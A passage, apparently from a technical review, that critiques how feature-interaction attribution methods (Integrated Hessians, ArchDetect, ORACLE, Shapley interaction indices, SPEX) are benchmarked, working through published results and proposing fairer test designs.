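The Remove and Retrain benchmark tests single-feature scores by deleting the features that a method ranks highest, retraining the model and measuring how much accuracy falls. Janizek and colleagues adapted it for interactions in their 2020 preprint on Integrated Hessians. Deleting both features of a pair would not isolate their interaction, because it also removes their main effects. In x₁ + x₂ + 0.1x₃x₄, deleting x₁ and x₂ lowers accuracy the most, although the only interaction is between x₃ and x₄.

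One study tested the methods by removing interactions from the labels. Its data had ten independent, normally distributed features, and each label was a weighted sum of 20 of the 45 possible pair terms. The study removed a term from a row by multiplying it by random noise, then retrained the network five times and measured its error. A method that finds the largest terms first makes the error rise fastest.

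They repeated this for five kinds of term: products, maximums, minimums, and the cosine and hyperbolic tangent of a sum. Integrated Hessians beat the plain Hessian, contextual decomposition and Neural Interaction Detection on all five. According to the appendix, a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index did equally well but needed much more computation, although according to the main text, Integrated Hessians beat every existing method. Neural Interaction Detection was at a disadvantage because it gives one ranking for the whole dataset, while the others could select different terms for each row.

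The removed terms also contain main effects. For example, max(x₁, x₂) is partly a sum of main effects, and multiplying it by noise destroys them along with the interaction.

The same issue may explain some strange results in a smaller test. Janizek and colleagues trained networks on five features and all ten of their pairs, with weights from 10 to 1, and measured the rank correlation between true and estimated interactions.

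| Method | Products, whole dataset | Products, single rows | Min and max, whole dataset | Min and max, single rows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Hessians | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Plain Hessian | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | −0.09 |
| Neural Interaction Detection | 0.86 | – | 0.88 | – |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.79 | 0.00 | −0.29 | 0.00 |

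A likely reason the Shapley scores fell to 0.27 is that the test treated a term's whole value as its "true" contribution. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, max(x₁, x₂) is 2, but its interaction effect relative to a baseline of zeros is 2 − 2 − 1 + 0 = −1. The test would therefore count the sign as wrong for a method that measured this effect perfectly. Sampling error cannot explain the fall, because the Shapley scores were exact.

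### Did the model learn the planted function?

When a test uses a trained model, the model may not have learned some of the planted interactions, and a detector that correctly reports them as absent is marked wrong. This can happen even when the model is highly accurate. In the test with weights from 10 to 1, the smallest product accounts for only 1/385 of the variance, so a network could miss it entirely and still have an R² above 0.99. The perfect rank correlations suggest that this network did learn it, but a test with a weaker detector would not show whether the network had.

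Correlation makes the problem much worse. If x₁ and x₂ are standard normal features with correlation r, the best multiple of x₁² + x₂² reproduces a share of the variance of x₁x₂ equal to

4r²/(1 + r²)².

That share is zero for independent features, 64% at a correlation of 0.5 and 99% at 0.9. A model trained on strongly correlated data could therefore replace a planted product with two main effects and lose almost no accuracy. The synthetic tests of Integrated Hessians and nearly all of the ten-function suite use independent features, so they provide little evidence of how the methods handle strongly correlated features.

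### Archipelago's AND terms

In 2020 Tsang and colleagues tested ArchDetect, the detector in their Archipelago framework, on four functions, three of which seemed to defeat every rival. Each has 40 features, equal to 1 at the input and −1 at the baseline, and each includes the sum of all the features as main effects. The first function adds products of pairs. The other three add AND terms, which equal 1 when a condition is met and −1 otherwise:

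- The second function has one term that needs features 1–20 at their input values and another that needs features 11–30 at theirs.
- The third is the same, except that the first term needs features 1–20 at the baseline.
- The fourth has a three-way term, with features 1 and 2 at their input values and feature 3 at the baseline, plus the term for features 11–30.

| Function | ArchDetect | Two-way analysis of variance | Neural Interaction Detection | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor index |
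| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Second | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Third | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Fourth | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The AND terms suit ArchDetect, which tests each pair of features twice, once with all the other features present and once with all of them masked. Two features in a 20-way AND interact only when the other 18 have the required values, and one of ArchDetect's two contexts always provides those values. Tsang and colleagues say that they designed the functions for these contexts, and that the other methods fail because they were not built to detect such interactions.

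That explanation is wrong for the two Shapley indices. The Shapley interaction index treats a pair as a single block and shuffles it among the 18 other features. The block comes after all of them in one of its 19 possible positions, so the pair's exact score is 1/19 of the AND term. The exact Shapley-Taylor score is 1/190 of that term. Pairs that do not interact score exactly zero under both indices. Ranking pairs by the absolute size of their exact scores would give both indices an AUC of 1.0 on all four functions.

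The chance-level results must therefore come from the estimates. The preprint mentions random feature orderings and random contexts but not how many of each, so it is worth calculating what different numbers would produce.

The published Shapley-Taylor scores for the second, third and fourth functions match what one would expect from a single random ordering of the features. In the second function, an ordering gives a nonzero result only for the last two features added in each AND term. It therefore finds two of the 335 true pairs, for an AUC of 0.50. In the third function, the baseline term switches off when the first of its features is added, which reveals all 19 pairs containing that feature and raises the AUC to 0.53. The expected AUC for the fourth is about 0.51.

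The results for the Shapley interaction index are consistent with a different sampling method, in which a coin flip decides whether each other feature is present. All 18 other features would then be present in only one of 262,144 contexts on average, so sampling would almost never detect a pair in a 20-way AND. Coin flips would also estimate the Banzhaf index instead of the Shapley one. Sampling even one context per pair with the correct weights should have given an AUC of about 0.53 on the second and third functions. This doesn't prove what the code did, but it shows that the table provides very little evidence about the indices themselves.

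Neural Interaction Detection posed another difficulty because it needs a trained network. If the training inputs had been random combinations of 1 and −1, a 20-way AND would have been true in about one row in a million, and the network would have had nothing to learn.

ArchDetect has the advantage of needing few model runs. SHAP-IQ would be a fairer method to compare it with today, because it can start with the same masked inputs that ArchDetect uses, namely all those that keep or mask at most two features.

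An AND term can also reverse the result. Suppose a term needs features 1 and 2 at their input values and features 3 and 4 at the baseline. ArchDetect finds the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} but misses the other four pairs, because features 1 and 3, for example, interact only when 2 is at its input value and 4 is at the baseline. It would report two separate pairs instead of one group of four features. The exact Shapley interaction index is nonzero for all six pairs.

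### ORACLE

A more recent comparison, *ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025), defines the true interactions by the trained network instead of the function that generated the data, so that methods aren't penalised for missing interactions the network never learned. The true interaction of a pair of features is its functional ANOVA component under conditional averaging, and the interaction's strength is the typical size of that component over the data.

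Their method estimates these parts by dividing each feature's range into a few bins and fitting the network's outputs by least squares. The fit uses a constant, a table of main effects for each feature and a two-way table for each pair of features. The method then shifts the tables so that main effects average zero and every row and column of a pair table sums to zero. The strength of an interaction is the root mean square of its pair table. Plotting a pair table as a heat map shows where in the data the two features interact.

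The comparison covered three regression tasks: an artificial one with five binary features, aerofoil noise (five features) and the movement of a robot arm (eight). Another test used eight summary features from an image model and eight from BERT. Each score below measures how closely a method's top five pairs match the true top five, with the most weight on the first places. A perfect ranking scores 1.

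| Method | Artificial | Aerofoil | Robot arm | Image model | BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ORACLE | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| SHAP-IQ | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| SVARM-IQ | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| KernelSHAP-IQ | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

Even a random order can score fairly high on this measure. Five features form only ten pairs, and if the pairs' strengths ran evenly from 10 down to 1, a random order would score about 0.65. In the aerofoil results, ORACLE's confidence interval (0.69 to 1.00) lies within KernelSHAP-IQ's (0.59 to 1.00), although Kim and colleagues say that ORACLE's intervals are consistently above those of its rivals.

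ORACLE has an advantage on the tabular tasks because the truth is defined by the quantity ORACLE estimates. An even simpler method, which averages the outputs in each cell of a pair's grid separately, scored 0.99 on the aerofoil data. The high score is unsurprising because this method is close to the definition of the truth. When features are correlated, conditional averages can contain interactions that the network does not compute, as shown earlier for x₁ + x₂. A method that correctly left these out would lose points.

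The competing methods used a fixed number of samples, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other settings might narrow the gap. Five features give only 32 masked inputs and eight give 256, so computing exact scores would have been practical. In the artificial task, the planted function contains no interactions among more than two features. All the efficient indices give identical scores for such a function, so if the network learned it well, Faith-Shap's 0.89 reflects its estimator and settings.

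One of the other measures checks whether a method locates the regions where an interaction is strongest. ORACLE scored zero on it in the artificial task, the only task whose function it can represent perfectly. But each planted interaction in that task is a multiple of xⱼxₖ, with both features equal to −1 or 1, so its absolute size is the same everywhere and it has no strongest region.

The results for the image model and BERT are the most informative, because they are unfavourable to the authors' own method. Kim and colleagues suggest that the features in these two cases combine in ways that a coarse grid cannot capture. A grid with too many bins also works poorly, because some of its cells contain little data. On the aerofoil task, ORACLE's score fell from 0.98 with five bins per feature to 0.85 with nine.

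### Evidence beyond planted functions

Success on a planted function does not show that an explanation is useful in practice. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) proposes grading methods on five tiers of evidence. It compares SPEX with iterative random forests, which find groups of features that repeatedly appear together on decision-tree paths and keep those that recur when the data are resampled.

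| What the tier asks for | SPEX | Iterative random forests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An accurate model and a faithful, relevant explanation | partial | robust |
| Results that independent experts can check at scale | partial | partial |
| Stable results with a clear shared meaning | unaddressed | robust |
| Success across many datasets and known truths | partial | partial |
| New predictions that later experiments confirm | unaddressed | robust |

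Sanchez and Yu's main criticism of SPEX is that researchers may find it hard to say what the interactions it reports among words or sentences represent. The HotpotQA labels used to check SPEX list supporting facts but do not record how the facts combine. Sanchez and Yu also note that SPEX was tested on only a handful of datasets, and they think it does not lead to actions that improve a model's reasoning.

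The criticism about labels is sound. The lowest grade on the last tier seems too harsh, because the SPEX researchers used an interaction to choose which words to replace in the altered trolley problem, and the model's errors nearly disappeared. But that was a single prompt, and Sanchez and Yu were considering only the HotpotQA application. Their grades are judgements, made without new experiments. Yu helped develop both methods, and iterative random forests inspired the framework and received the best grades. The framework may therefore favor that method, just as a set of test functions can favor its authors' method.

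The work on iterative random forests provides stronger evidence. In a study of an inherited heart disease, biologists reviewed a list that mixed the method's highly ranked genes and gene interactions with middling and random candidates, without knowing which were which. Laboratory experiments later confirmed four of the five suggestions.

### Do interaction scores help people?

There is less evidence from users. Sanchez and Yu describe a test in which urologists reviewed explanations of a BERT model that grades prostate cancer from pathology reports. The explanations helped the urologists tell better models from worse ones. However, the explanations consisted of influential words, found with a version of contextual decomposition for transformers, so the result does not show that interaction scores would help. The studies of phrase trees described earlier are similarly limited because they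 mostly measured trust or tested single phrases.

A direct test would give one group single-feature scores and another group the same scores plus interactions, then ask both to predict how the model responds to edited inputs. Another version could test debugging, using a model with a planted fault, such as a wrong answer that appears only when two specific words occur together, and comparing how often each group finds it. A third group should receive false but plausible interactions, since an explanation may make people more confident even when it is wrong.

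### What a fair test would include

Some of the problems above are easy to fix. Researchers can query the planted function itself, which separates a detector's errors from those of a trained model. When a test uses a trained model, they can compute a few discrete derivatives to confirm that the model learned each planted term. Studies should give all methods the same number of model runs and report results for several such numbers. For functions with up to about 20 features, they should also report exact scores. For larger planted functions, researchers can often derive the exact scores from the formula, as with the 1/19 above. Doing so would have exposed the problem with Archipelago's comparison.

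Every index also needs two separate scores. One measures how close the estimates are to the index's exact values, as the benchmark by Muschalik and colleagues does. The other measures whether those exact values identify the planted interactions. A combined score can't distinguish a good index with a poor estimator from a poor index. For groups of three or more features, test designers should specify in advance which pairs count as true and why, or score the whole groups instead.

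The choice of test functions matters most. A test suite should vary the size of the main effects, the correlation between features and the order of the interactions, and include some purely additive functions to measure false alarms. It should also include cases that break each method's assumptions, preferably chosen by someone who did not develop any of the methods. ArchDetect should be tested on interactions that appear only when some features are present and others are masked, ORACLE on effects that change sharply within a bin, and tree-based searches such as ProxySPEX on high-order interactions whose smaller subsets have no effect.
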